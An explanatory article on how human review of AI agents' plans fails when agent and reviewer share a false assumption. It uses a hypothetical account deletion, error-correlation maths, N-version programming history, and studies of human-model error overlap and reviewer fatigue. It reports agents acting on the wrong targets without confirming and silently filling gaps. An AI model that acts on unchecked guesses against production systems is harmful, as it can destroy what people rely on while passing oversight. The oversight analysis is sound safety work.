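# Shared assumptions in human review of plans made by AI agents

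## What a plan review checks, and what a shared assumption hides

Plan review is a way for people to keep control of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools, for example by editing files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages. Before acting, many agents can write out the steps they intend to take (the plan) and wait for a person (the reviewer) to accept, edit or reject them.

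Plan review relies on the reviewer noticing what the agent got wrong. This is often reasonable, since someone who knows a company's systems can spot a step in the wrong order or a command aimed at the wrong server. Review works much less well when the agent and the reviewer share a false assumption, because the plan then looks right to both of them and approval adds little protection.

### How a plan reaches the reviewer

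Plan review is a standard feature of tools for programmers. A coding agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and users who have to approve each one start to stop paying attention to the prompts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives this as the reason for Plan Mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user sees the whole plan at the start and reviews the overall strategy rather than each step. In Anthropic's experience, the strategy is where users most want to exercise judgement.

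While it plans, Claude Code reads files and runs exploratory commands, but it normally can't edit the code. It then shows the user a short menu with options to approve the plan and let the agent work in "auto mode", approve it but check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also press a key to open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. A user who approves the plan is therefore also deciding how closely anyone will watch its execution. In auto mode, a second model screens the agent's actions in place of the user, so the plan may be the last thing a person decides on. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, approving a plan is separate from approving the agent's actions, according to Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code*, and a user can approve a plan without starting it.

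Products also differ in how easily users can skip the review. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the review screen opens even if the user has switched on automatic approval of actions, and even if the plan is empty. With Jules, Google's coding agent, Google reassures users in *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* that if they navigate away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. In January 2026, Google added a second agent to criticise and refine plans that no person reviews. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5%.

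Several tools have the agent ask questions first. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks for clarification and then researches the codebase before producing a plan the user can edit. GitHub Copilot's plans include open questions for the user. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* introduces a tool that lets the command-line agent offer the user options instead of guessing. Anthropic also trains Claude for this by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing over assuming. These measures help when the agent registers a doubt, but not when a word seems to have only one meaning, because the agent then sees nothing to ask about.

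### What plans contain

A Copilot plan typically has a summary, ordered implementation steps and verification steps, according to Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode*. Plans that developers have saved alongside their code look similar. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) screened 36,710 GitHub repositories and found 85 plan files in ten of them, averaging 876 words. Of these files, 54 contained implementation steps, 46 listed the files and locations to change, and 40 included tests or other validation.

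Abubakar and colleagues sorted the plans' sections into nine categories, none of them for assumptions. The nearest are "project context" (29 files), which covers the current state of the system and its dependencies, and "design constraints and decisions" (21 files). The plans may still have stated their assumptions, because the researchers classified whole sections, and a stated assumption could easily appear in a section about something else. The sample is also lopsided, since 66 of the 85 files come from a single Salesforce repository and one developer contributed 64 of those. Still, the researchers recommend that tools create sections for the three most common categories by default. A plan built that way would show the reviewer what the agent will do, where, and how to tell when it has finished, but it would only by chance state what has to be true for the steps to work.

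OpenAI publishes a plan template for its coding agent Codex, and the template pulls in two directions. In OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* the agent has instructions to repeat any assumption it relies on, but none of the twelve headings in the model plan is for assumptions. Other instructions have the agent resolve ambiguity in the plan itself, with an explanation, and not leave key decisions to the reader. For a reviewer that is a mixed blessing. An ambiguity that the agent noticed comes with a reason attached, but it also arrives already settled. (Jules is an exception to the general pattern: Google lists "any assumptions or setup steps" among the things that a user will see in a plan.)

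### Valid steps, false premises

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A plan is a sort of argument that its steps will reach the goal, so a reviewer has to check whether the steps follow from the premises and whether the premises are true. The reviewer can usually check the steps by reading the plan, because it lists them all in order. Whether the premises are true depends on facts that are mostly not in the plan, such as what the database actually records and what customers do.

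In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent to delete inactive accounts. The agent plans to back up the data, select the 6,000 accounts with no login for 12 months, warn their owners, and delete the accounts. The reviewer, like the agent, takes "inactive" to mean "no login" and approves the plan. But 400 of those accounts belong to customers who use the service every day through a programming interface, which connects their software directly to the company's and doesn't record logins.

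Written out as an argument, the plan runs roughly as follows:

- The goal is to delete the accounts that nobody uses, and no others.
- Anyone who uses the service logs in.
- The login records for the past 12 months are complete.
- So the accounts with no login in 12 months are accounts that nobody uses, and deleting them achieves the goal.

The reasoning and the login records are fine, but the second line is false. That line is a load-bearing assumption, which is something the plan takes as true and would fail without. A rough test is to suppose the assumption is false and see whether the plan still reaches its goal. If the backup takes six hours instead of one, the deletion happens later and nothing else changes, so the guess about backup time is not load-bearing. If some customers use their accounts every day without logging in, the plan deletes accounts that are in use, so the second line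 is load-bearing.

Now suppose that the reviewer is conscientious and goes through the plan line by line.

| Step | What the reviewer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Back up | Does the copy cover all the accounts, and does a trial restore work? | Yes |
| Select | Does the query return exactly the accounts with no login for 12 months? | Yes, 6,000 of them |
| Warn | Does a message go to the owner of every selected account before the deletion? | Yes |
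| Delete | Does the command touch the selected accounts and nothing else? | Yes |

Every step passes, and a spot check of the data would pass too. Suppose the reviewer draws 20 of the 6,000 accounts at random. There is about a three in four chance that at least one belongs to a customer who uses the interface. The reviewer opens that account's record, sees no login for a year, and marks it as correct. The evidence of the mistake is on the screen, but the reviewer is checking only for logins, not for whether the customer uses the account in another way.

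The plan's safeguards also offer little protection. The backup preserves the 400 customers' data, but they still lose the service. The warning is the only step that might reveal the mistake, if a customer reads it and replies. But software that runs unattended may belong to an account whose listed address nobody reads, and any reply would come after the approval, so the review itself would still have missed the mistake. A query of the interface's traffic would immediately expose the error, but nothing in the plan gives the reviewer a reason to ask for one.

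This is a shared-assumption error, a flaw that the reviewer misses because he or she holds the same false assumption as the planner. The two need not have discussed the assumption or got it from the same source. The reviewer can also be the person who made the request, in which case one person's mistake may be enough. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied what four early adopters of coding agents had written about their work, and found that all four fix purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. A requester who wrote "inactive" with logins in mind will find the same reading in the plan and recognise it as what he or she intended.

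That differs from the misunderstandings developers usually report. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 65% step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. In those cases, the developer's understanding differed from the agent's, so the developer could notice the difference.

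### Three reasons for a miss

An approval looks the same in the log whatever the reviewer was thinking. The reviewer of the account deletion may have read every line and approved because she would have written the same query herself. If so, more time or a reminder to be careful won't help, because the query will still look correct to her. She needs information from outside the plan, or a colleague who doesn't share her belief.

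Another reviewer might defer. Deference means accepting a plan because the agent produced it or because it looks competent, without holding its assumptions oneself. Imagine that he maintains the programming interface and knows perfectly well that its users never log in. He sees a tidy query and a sensible backup, supposes that the agent has dealt with such cases, and approves. The missing fact was in his head the whole time, so the remedy is to get it out before he reads the plan, for instance by asking him which accounts would be safe to delete. (The same question helps to tell the two reviewers apart. Her answer would be "the ones with no login for a year".)

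Another possibility is that the reviewer did not look. There is good evidence that this happens with requests to approve single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that changed the text of one permission prompt per session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which strongly suggests fatigue. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said that they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%.

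Plans seem to get more attention than permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. It published these figures to justify a change to the prompts, so the figure for plans was somewhat incidental. The 39% also doesn't measure the miss rate, meaning the share of flawed plans that a reviewer accepts, because nobody counted how many of the plans were flawed. It presumably includes many rejections over matters of taste, since the menu's way to request any change is to decline the plan and keep planning.

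The remedy for a reviewer who does not look is to ask less often, at moments when the answer matters, and not to let a timer answer for them. But a reviewer who reads plans properly and believes that customers log in will still approve the deletion of the 400 accounts. Asking for a judgement in advance draws out what a deferring reviewer knows, but gets nothing new from one who shares the agent's belief. That reviewer needs an external check, a test whose result depends on the world and not on the opinion of planner or reviewer. One example is a count of recent traffic through the interface, which would come out at 400 whatever anybody believed about logins, though somebody would still have to read it.

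## How much a second look is worth when errors are correlated

A reviewer who shares the agent's false belief about logins may still review other plans well and be wrong only one time in ten overall. The protection she gives depends on whether she makes mistakes on the same plans as the agent, and nobody can work that out from her accuracy alone.

### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose that each plan turns on one yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain group of accounts is safe to delete. The agent answers the question in its plan. The reviewer answers it separately and rejects the plan if the two answers differ. A flawed plan then gets through only when both are wrong. (This leaves out reviewers who defer or don't look, who let through more.)

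Let *p* be the share of questions the agent gets wrong and *q* the share the reviewer gets wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whether the agent is right or wrong, the chance that both are wrong is *pq*.

To allow for a relation between the errors, give the agent a score A of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and give the reviewer a score B in the same way. The averages of A and B are *p* and *q*. The product AB is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the chance that both are wrong. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here comes to:

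covariance = P(both wrong) − *pq*

The variance of A is the average of A² minus *p*². Since A is always 0 or 1, A² is the same as A, so the variance is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1−*p*). The variance of B is *q*(1−*q*) for the same reason. The error correlation φ (phi) is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two judges are always wrong together. Rearranging gives the formula for the joint error:

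P(both wrong) = *pq* + φ√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*))

Suppose the agent and the reviewer are each wrong on 10% of plans, so *p* = *q* = 0.1. The first term is then 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. A realistic value for φ is 0.41, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured between people and language models in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.41 × 0.09, or about 4.7%. Out of 1,000 plans, the agent gets 100 wrong. The reviewer misses about 47 of those, although she is wrong on only 10% of plans overall. An independent reviewer with the same overall error rate would miss 10.

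The table gives the same calculation for other values of φ, along with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans that a reviewer rejects.

| φ | Both wrong | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 28% | 8% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% | 47% | 6% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 64% | 4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |

All five reviewers are equally accurate, but the last column shows that those who share more of the agent's errors also reject fewer good plans. The reviewer disagrees with the agent on 18% of plans at φ = 0 and on about 11% at φ = 0.41. A team that rates reviewers by how rarely they hold up good work will therefore tend to prefer the ones who catch the fewest of the agent's errors.

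### Why φ depends on the error rates

Putting a φ from a published study into the formula with one's own error rates can give a badly wrong result.

If the agent's error rate stays at 10% and φ at 0.41, but the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the formula gives a joint error of 8.6%, so the reviewer misses 86% of the agent's errors. At the same φ, a reviewer who is wrong only 2% of the time misses 19% of them. A reviewer can therefore be nearly useless or fairly good when φ is 0.41, depending on the reviewer's own error rate.

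The maximum possible φ depends on the error rates, because the two judges can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the joint error can be at most 10%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.51, so a φ of 0.41 is close to the worst possible case for that pair. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer 2%, the maximum is 0.43, and a φ of 0.41 means that nearly all of the reviewer's errors fall on plans the agent also got wrong. φ also has a minimum, because the joint error can't be less than zero. If both judges are wrong 10% of the time, that minimum is about −0.11.

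The people and models that Shi and colleagues compared were each wrong about a third of the time. The 47% miss rate therefore illustrates how much correlation can matter, but it doesn't predict the rate for a team whose agent and reviewer are wrong on a tenth of plans. A team that wants a prediction has to count how many of its own agent's errors its reviewers missed.

### Correlation from difficulty alone

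Two people who have never spoken can make the same mistake just because some tasks are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* for computer programs that run side by side as backups for each other, but the mathematics applies to any two judges.

For each task *x*, let θ(*x*) be the chance that a judge drawn at random from some pool gets it wrong. Draw two judges separately and give both the same task. Neither influences the other, so the chance that both get this task wrong is θ(*x*)². To get the chance for tasks in general, average over all of them. Writing E for an average, and using the fact that the variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E θ)², this gives:

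P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

The term (E θ)² is the joint error under independence. The variance term is zero if every task is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if tasks differ in difficulty, judges from the same pool are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, with θ = 0.02, and the other 10% are traps, with θ = 0.82. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, so each judge is wrong 10% of the time, as before. But the chance that both are wrong is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², which is 6.8% rather than 1%. If one judge is the agent and the other is the reviewer, the reviewer misses 68% of the agent's errors.

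This happens because the agent's errors are concentrated in traps. When the agent gets a task wrong, there is an 82% chance that the task was a trap, and the reviewer is wrong on 82% of traps. Her good record comes almost entirely from easy tasks, where the agent seldom made mistakes. "Delete the inactive accounts" could well be such a trap, since anyone who has used a website is likely to think of logins first.

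The example also gives another reason not to borrow a φ from elsewhere. Suppose better documentation halves everybody's chance of error on every task, to 0.01 on the easy ones and 0.41 on the traps. The traps are the same tasks and are just as hard relative to the others, but φ drops from 0.64 to 0.30, and the miss rate drops to 34%.

Eckhardt and Lee drew both judges from one pool, which is a questionable way to describe an agent and a person. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, let each judge come from a different pool with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A(*x*) is the agent's chance of getting task *x* wrong and θ_B(*x*) is the reviewer's, then:

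P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

When the agent and the reviewer have different traps, the chance that both are wrong depends on the covariance between their error rates across tasks, which can be negative. Suppose each has traps in a different tenth of the tasks, and is wrong on 82% of those tasks and 2% of the others. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the chance that both are wrong is 2 × 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02², or 0.36%. The reviewer therefore misses 3.6% of the agent's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

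A more accurate reviewer can therefore catch fewer of the agent's errors. A person who is wrong 20% of the time on every sort of task would miss 20% of them. The reviewer who tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent is wrong only 10% of the time overall, but misses 68%. A reviewer's miss rate falls below what independent errors would give only if the reviewer finds the tasks that are hard for the agent easier than usual. An expert on the programming interface might do so for the account deletion, but when a request confuses everybody, there may be no such reviewer.

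### The experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. With three versions, that output is still correct if only one fails.

The idea of redundant software came from hardware, where a spare part is useful because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. Software faults are design faults, though, and nothing guarantees that separate teams will make different ones. A later study in this tradition, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, starts from this contrast and says that how much redundancy helps depends on how far design faults show up as independent failures. A false premise in a plan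 is much more like a design fault than a worn part.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that processed radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on one million test inputs. The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as their separate failure rates would produce if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level but limited their conclusion to the particular problem the students programmed.

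The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, regarded the independence of programming efforts as its fundamental conjecture. He had also suggested that combining versions that had not been through the usual verification and testing might give more reliability for less money. He and other defenders objected that the programmers were inexperienced and that the experiment had skipped parts of the disciplined process the method calls for. These are fair points about how far the result generalises, but they are weaker as a defence of independence, partly because the defenders' own experiments had also relied on students, and partly because a better process would have to make the remaining errors fall in different places as well as reduce their number.

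The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. The experiment undermined the practice of multiplying the versions' failure rates together and treating the tiny product as the system's failure rate. It is easy to do the same with plan review, for example by reasoning that an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time must together be wrong 1% of the time. The experiment did not show that several versions are no better than one. Les Hatton later argued that a developer who can afford several versions should build them, because even with correlated failures the combination is likely to beat a single program. Other researchers replied that his argument relies on the advantage continuing to grow as the individual programs improve, which may not happen.

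The question is topical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made each one cheap to write.

### How often people and models are wrong together

Knight and Leveson compared programmers with other programmers, but plan review involves a model and a person. Three studies from 2026 measure the overlap between their errors in different ways.

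An October study by Shi and colleagues comes closest to the setting of plan review. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. People recruited online answered them, and the researchers took the most common answer among three raters. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions.

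The people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%. When Sonnet was wrong, the people were also wrong 63% of the time. The two models' errors were more strongly correlated, with a φ of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the people. On seven of the eight datasets, the people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate than the people overall. Littlewood and Miller's formula allows for this, since a weaker second judge can be worth more than a stronger one when it and the first judge find different questions hard.

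φ, calculated for each dataset from the published accuracies, varies widely around this average. For people and Sonnet, it is about 0.18 on questions about which of two replies a user preferred, and close to zero on a small set of questions about bias. It is about 0.57 on the robot tasks, which are the nearest thing in the study to approving a plan. People were wrong on 15% of the robot tasks overall, but on 54% of those that Sonnet got wrong.

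That gap between 15% and 54% is the best available illustration of how misleading a reviewer's overall accuracy can be, but it comes from eleven people's answers, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The people were still of some use as a check. Excluding the longest tasks, they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they would have accepted.

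Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people and models could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The images resembled evidence in consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels and spoiled food. The set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes from six image generators. Each of the 136 participants judged 20 images, and four models judged every image. The researchers recorded whether each judgment was correct and correlated the results between judges. The correlation between people and any one model was between 0.26 and 0.34, while the correlation between models was between 0.66 and 0.84.

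The majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of images, compared with the 8.7% expected if their errors were independent, so Tan and colleagues understate the correlation when they describe the errors as largely uncorrelated. People failed to correct 45% of the models' errors, though they were wrong on only 26% of images overall. The true overlap may well be larger, because most images had only a few human answers, and guesswork in so few answers pulls the measured correlation towards zero.

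Much of the overlap seems to arise because some fakes are hard for both people and models to spot, as the theory would predict. People caught 93% of the fakes from one generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, and the average model caught 98%. For fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, those rates fell to 49% and 6%. Because the same generators are hard for both, a person and a model that failed independently on the images from any one generator would still both miss 25.5% of all the fakes, rather than the 19.5% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

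The models never called a real photograph fake, whereas people did so 36% of the time. Part of the low correlation therefore reflects how suspicious each judge was rather than what each could see, but part of it came from differences in knowledge. One picture showed burnt toast on a plate next to freshly diced tomatoes. All four models judged it real with high confidence, citing natural textures and lighting. One participant called it fake because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. A plan reviewer who knows how customers use a service is in the same position as that participant.

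Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked whether prompting can make a model's errors less like a person's. They compared GPT-5 models with human forecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and on predictions of the effect sizes in 43 social science experiments from a programme called TESS. The correlation between the models' and forecasters' errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on TESS.

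These numbers are not comparable with the φ of 0.41, because they are based on how far each forecast missed rather than on whether an answer was right or wrong. They also include error that comes from the event itself being unpredictable. If a person and a model both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have missed by 70 points in the same direction, even if neither made a mistake.

Byun and Wilder tried to lower the correlation with several prompts, including ones that asked the model to predict and correct human errors, reason differently from people, or take a contrarian view. Asking it to correct human errors on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995. The contrarian prompt worked best, lowering the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and −0.338 on TESS. The TESS result was the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

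Even then the benefit was small. When Byun and Wilder combined the human and model forecasts, the contrarian prompt reduced the average squared error on ForecastBench from 0.154 to 0.153. On TESS the combined error fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049, but the model's own forecasts got worse. A model's errors can become less like a person's just because it makes new ones, so a lower correlation helps only if the model stays reasonably accurate.

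Byun and Wilder's theory explains why they cared about the sign of the correlation. They imagine a person who has to decide how much weight to give a model's forecasts without knowing how good those forecasts are. If the errors are negatively correlated and the forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth, there is always some weight that is guaranteed to help. If the errors may be positively correlated, there is a guarantee only when:

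γ < δ × (the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest covariance the model's forecasts might have with the truth. For a person whose forecasts contain little noise, the right-hand side is small, so even a slight tendency to err together removes the guarantee. The model would still help such a person if they knew exactly how its forecasts related to the truth, but without that knowledge they can't be sure of using it well.

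### The same item or the same answer

All of these correlations measure how often two judges are wrong on the same item. A shared-assumption error also requires both judges to give the same wrong answer.

The reviewer of the account deletion might think "inactive" means "has stopped paying". She would be as wrong as the agent, and a study that scored both would record a joint error. But she would object to a query that selects accounts by their logins. Her reading wouldn't have protected all 400 customers if some were on a free plan, but the disagreement would show that the word has more than one meaning, and somebody would probably then ask what the company wants.

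On yes-or-no questions, such as those about the photographs and the robot tasks, two people who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. On open questions their wrong answers can differ, and this can matter a great deal. One of Shi and colleagues' questions asked raters to identify a Danish film director from a chain of birth years. Two of the three people who answered without help got it wrong, and they named different directors. If the wrong answers differed in half of the joint errors in the earlier example, the share of plans that are flawed and still get through would drop from 4.7% to about 2.3%.

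*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures of the 27 programs back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made unrelated mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. Programs that fail in different ways may give different outputs, and a system that compares outputs can then at least detect that something is wrong.

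So for plans that depend on an open question, φ overstates how many flawed plans a reviewer would approve, provided that she has formed her own answer. But a plan reviewer normally sees the agent's answer first. The correlations from these studies all come from people and models who answered separately, and none of the studies measured what people missed when reviewing an agent's plan. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before choosing were right on only 21% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37% for raters without help. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, so the help may not account for the whole difference, but the result suggests that a correlation between separate answers could understate the overlap in a real review. The correlation could also overstate it, because the raters were unfamiliar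 with the material, while someone reviewing a plan for her own company's database may know things about it that the agent could not find out.

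## How planner and reviewer come to hold the same assumption

The agent took "inactive" to mean "no login" before it wrote the account deletion plan, and the reviewer made the same assumption before she opened it. They could have come to share this assumption in several ways. The request may not have defined the word, so each used the conventional meaning. The model may have learned that convention from text that people wrote. Its developers may have trained it on ratings from people who thought as she does. Or she and the agent may have relied on the same outdated document. The evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others.

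### Gaps in the request

People never put everything that matters to them into a request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that their omissions are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the request has several reasonable readings. If the same person later reviews the plan, what they left out will seem just as obvious.

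Filling gaps is usually the right thing to do. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people doing a time-critical task received alerts from an AI system, some of which named a problem without its exact location. Someone going by the words alone would have picked a correct location 29% of the time. The participants' first click was correct after 92.7% of these alerts, and it came about half a second sooner than after alerts that gave every detail. The same tradeoff applies when an agent fills gaps in a person's instructions, since an agent that asked about every gap would be very hard to work with.

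So designers tell systems to guess where guessing is safe. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), which deals with systems that answer questions about tables of data, recommends assuming the most reasonable interpretation where a strong convention exists and asking the user where there is no basis for choosing one. For example, a system should ask for clarification if the question is "What is the average income?" and no place or population is given. By that rule, an agent told to delete inactive accounts should probably not ask, since "no login for a year" is a very strong convention for "inactive". The rule is sensible, but following it here still leads the agent to delete 400 accounts that customers use every day.

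In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models guess what people leave out. They collected 60 requirements that a developer might reasonably have across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), left some out of the prompt and checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, where conventions are nearly universal, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

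The rule missing from the account deletion is also conditional: if a customer connects through the programming interface, a lack of logins doesn't show that the account is unused. Yang and colleagues point out that developers easily overlook such requirements, because they tend to revise a prompt after looking at a few outputs, and the condition may not come up in any of them. So the gaps that models fill badly are probably largely the ones people don't notice they have left.

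The models in that study are old, and the strongest of them guessed best, so current agents may well do better. But Yang and colleagues also found that when they moved from one version of a model to the next, 5.9% of the unstated requirements regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A reviewer used to the agent handling something without being asked may keep assuming it will after an update.

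Omitting a constraint also tends to produce no visible sign that anything is missing. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents with a constraint missing from their instructions had a completion rate half a percentage point higher than agents with full instructions, but every completed run failed the checks for that constraint. The agents may have had no way to infer the constraint, so this is better evidence that the failure is hard to notice than that the agents reasoned poorly. Unclear or missing goals were much easier to notice. They cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for the information they needed.

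Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found something similar with research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. They took complete research questions and removed the scope (such as the period or the population), blurred the technical terms, or removed preferences about the answer. When they removed the scope or blurred the terms, the reports of all three agents generally met fewer of the original question's needs. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as well as before. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Checking those citations would not have revealed the problem to a reader, just as the reviewer of the account deletion finds only that the query does exactly what the plan describes.

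#### Guesses that differ from the requester's

Not every bad guess by an agent is a shared assumption. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, keeping the environment and the correct action the same. They tested five combinations of model and coding tool, four of them with small models.

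When the instruction identified its target uniquely, the agents hit a wrong target in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest instructions, which used phrases like "the old one" when several things matched, that rose to 75.1%. In the logs, the agents picked a plausible object from the surroundings rather than confirming which one the user meant. They acted almost as often on a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as on a contained one (65.5%).

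These numbers are alarming, but the agents ran without human approval, and a reviewer could have caught many of the errors. Someone who writes "delete the old one" has a particular object in mind and can see when the plan names a different one. Plan review is much better at catching errors caused by vague phrases like this than errors caused by a conventional word like "inactive", which leads the agent and the requester to the same answer, even if that answer is false.

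Clarifying questions have the same weakness. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, asked in 63% of runs at the second-highest level of vagueness about the action and in 50% at the highest. Ji and colleagues explain that a question about a missing target is easy to form because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. The word "inactive" doesn't give the agent a list of candidates to ask about.

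Whatever the agent chose then tends to remain in the plan after approval. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes a design called "default and edit", in which the system supplies a value for anything the user left open and treats the result as acceptable unless the user changes it. Plan review often works this way, and a user who assumes the same default as the agent has no reason to change it.

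### Habits and misconceptions learned from text

A language model learns people's conventions and mistakes, along with their knowledge, from human writing. If most people who write about "inactive" accounts mean accounts without logins, the model will tend to use the word that way too. The person reviewing its plan has probably read similar material, or learned from colleagues who had.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) provides some direct evidence from school multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. It measured how often models, when wrong, chose the students' most common wrong answer. The smallest model in the Qwen family did so 51.6% of the time, and the largest, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, did so 59.3% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. A larger model may make fewer mistakes, but here its mistakes were,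 if anything, a little more like the students'. These models tended to choose the same wrong answers as the students, which is closer to sharing an assumption than merely failing on the same questions.

The models may have copied the students' misconceptions from text, or the popular wrong option may be the most tempting one for anybody who half understands the question. Either way, the agent's error will look right to the reviewer.

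Other evidence suggests the opposite. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models a list of 50 popular myths, including the claims that people use only 10% of their brains and that handwriting reveals personality. The models judged between 8% and 24% of them true, compared with 51% and 63% for people in an earlier study. On these subjects, a model drafting a plan would often be right where its reviewer was wrong.

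Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data. If that is the reason, the result is encouraging only for misconceptions that someone has refuted in writing. The list of myths comes from a book that debunks them. The belief that customers log in is true of most services and false of this one, so it is unlikely that anyone has written a book refuting it.

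There is much less evidence about professional defaults of that kind. *Interacting with AI Reasoning Models* (Treude and Kula, 2025) describes a Google model that was asked to change a function so that it produced a PDF report. The model recommended PyFPDF, a library for simple documents, because, according to its reasoning, the request looked simple. A developer who needed images or elaborate layouts would have wanted something else, but one who would also have chosen the simplest library would have seen nothing odd in the recommendation. OpenAI's o1 suggested a different product, Foxit PDF, so models don't always share defaults with each other. One example doesn't show how often programmers and models make the same unexamined choice.

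Shi and colleagues found that people's and models' errors overlap. This could be because both learned from the same culture, or because some questions are hard for everyone. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary what a model learns from and see whether its mistakes change accordingly. Koopman and Zuccon propose a similar experiment, which would further train a model on text that supports or refutes the myths.

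### Training on human approval

After a model has learned from text, developers commonly train it further on human judgements. People compare or rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so a false belief common among raters can end up in the model even if the model had learned the truth from text.

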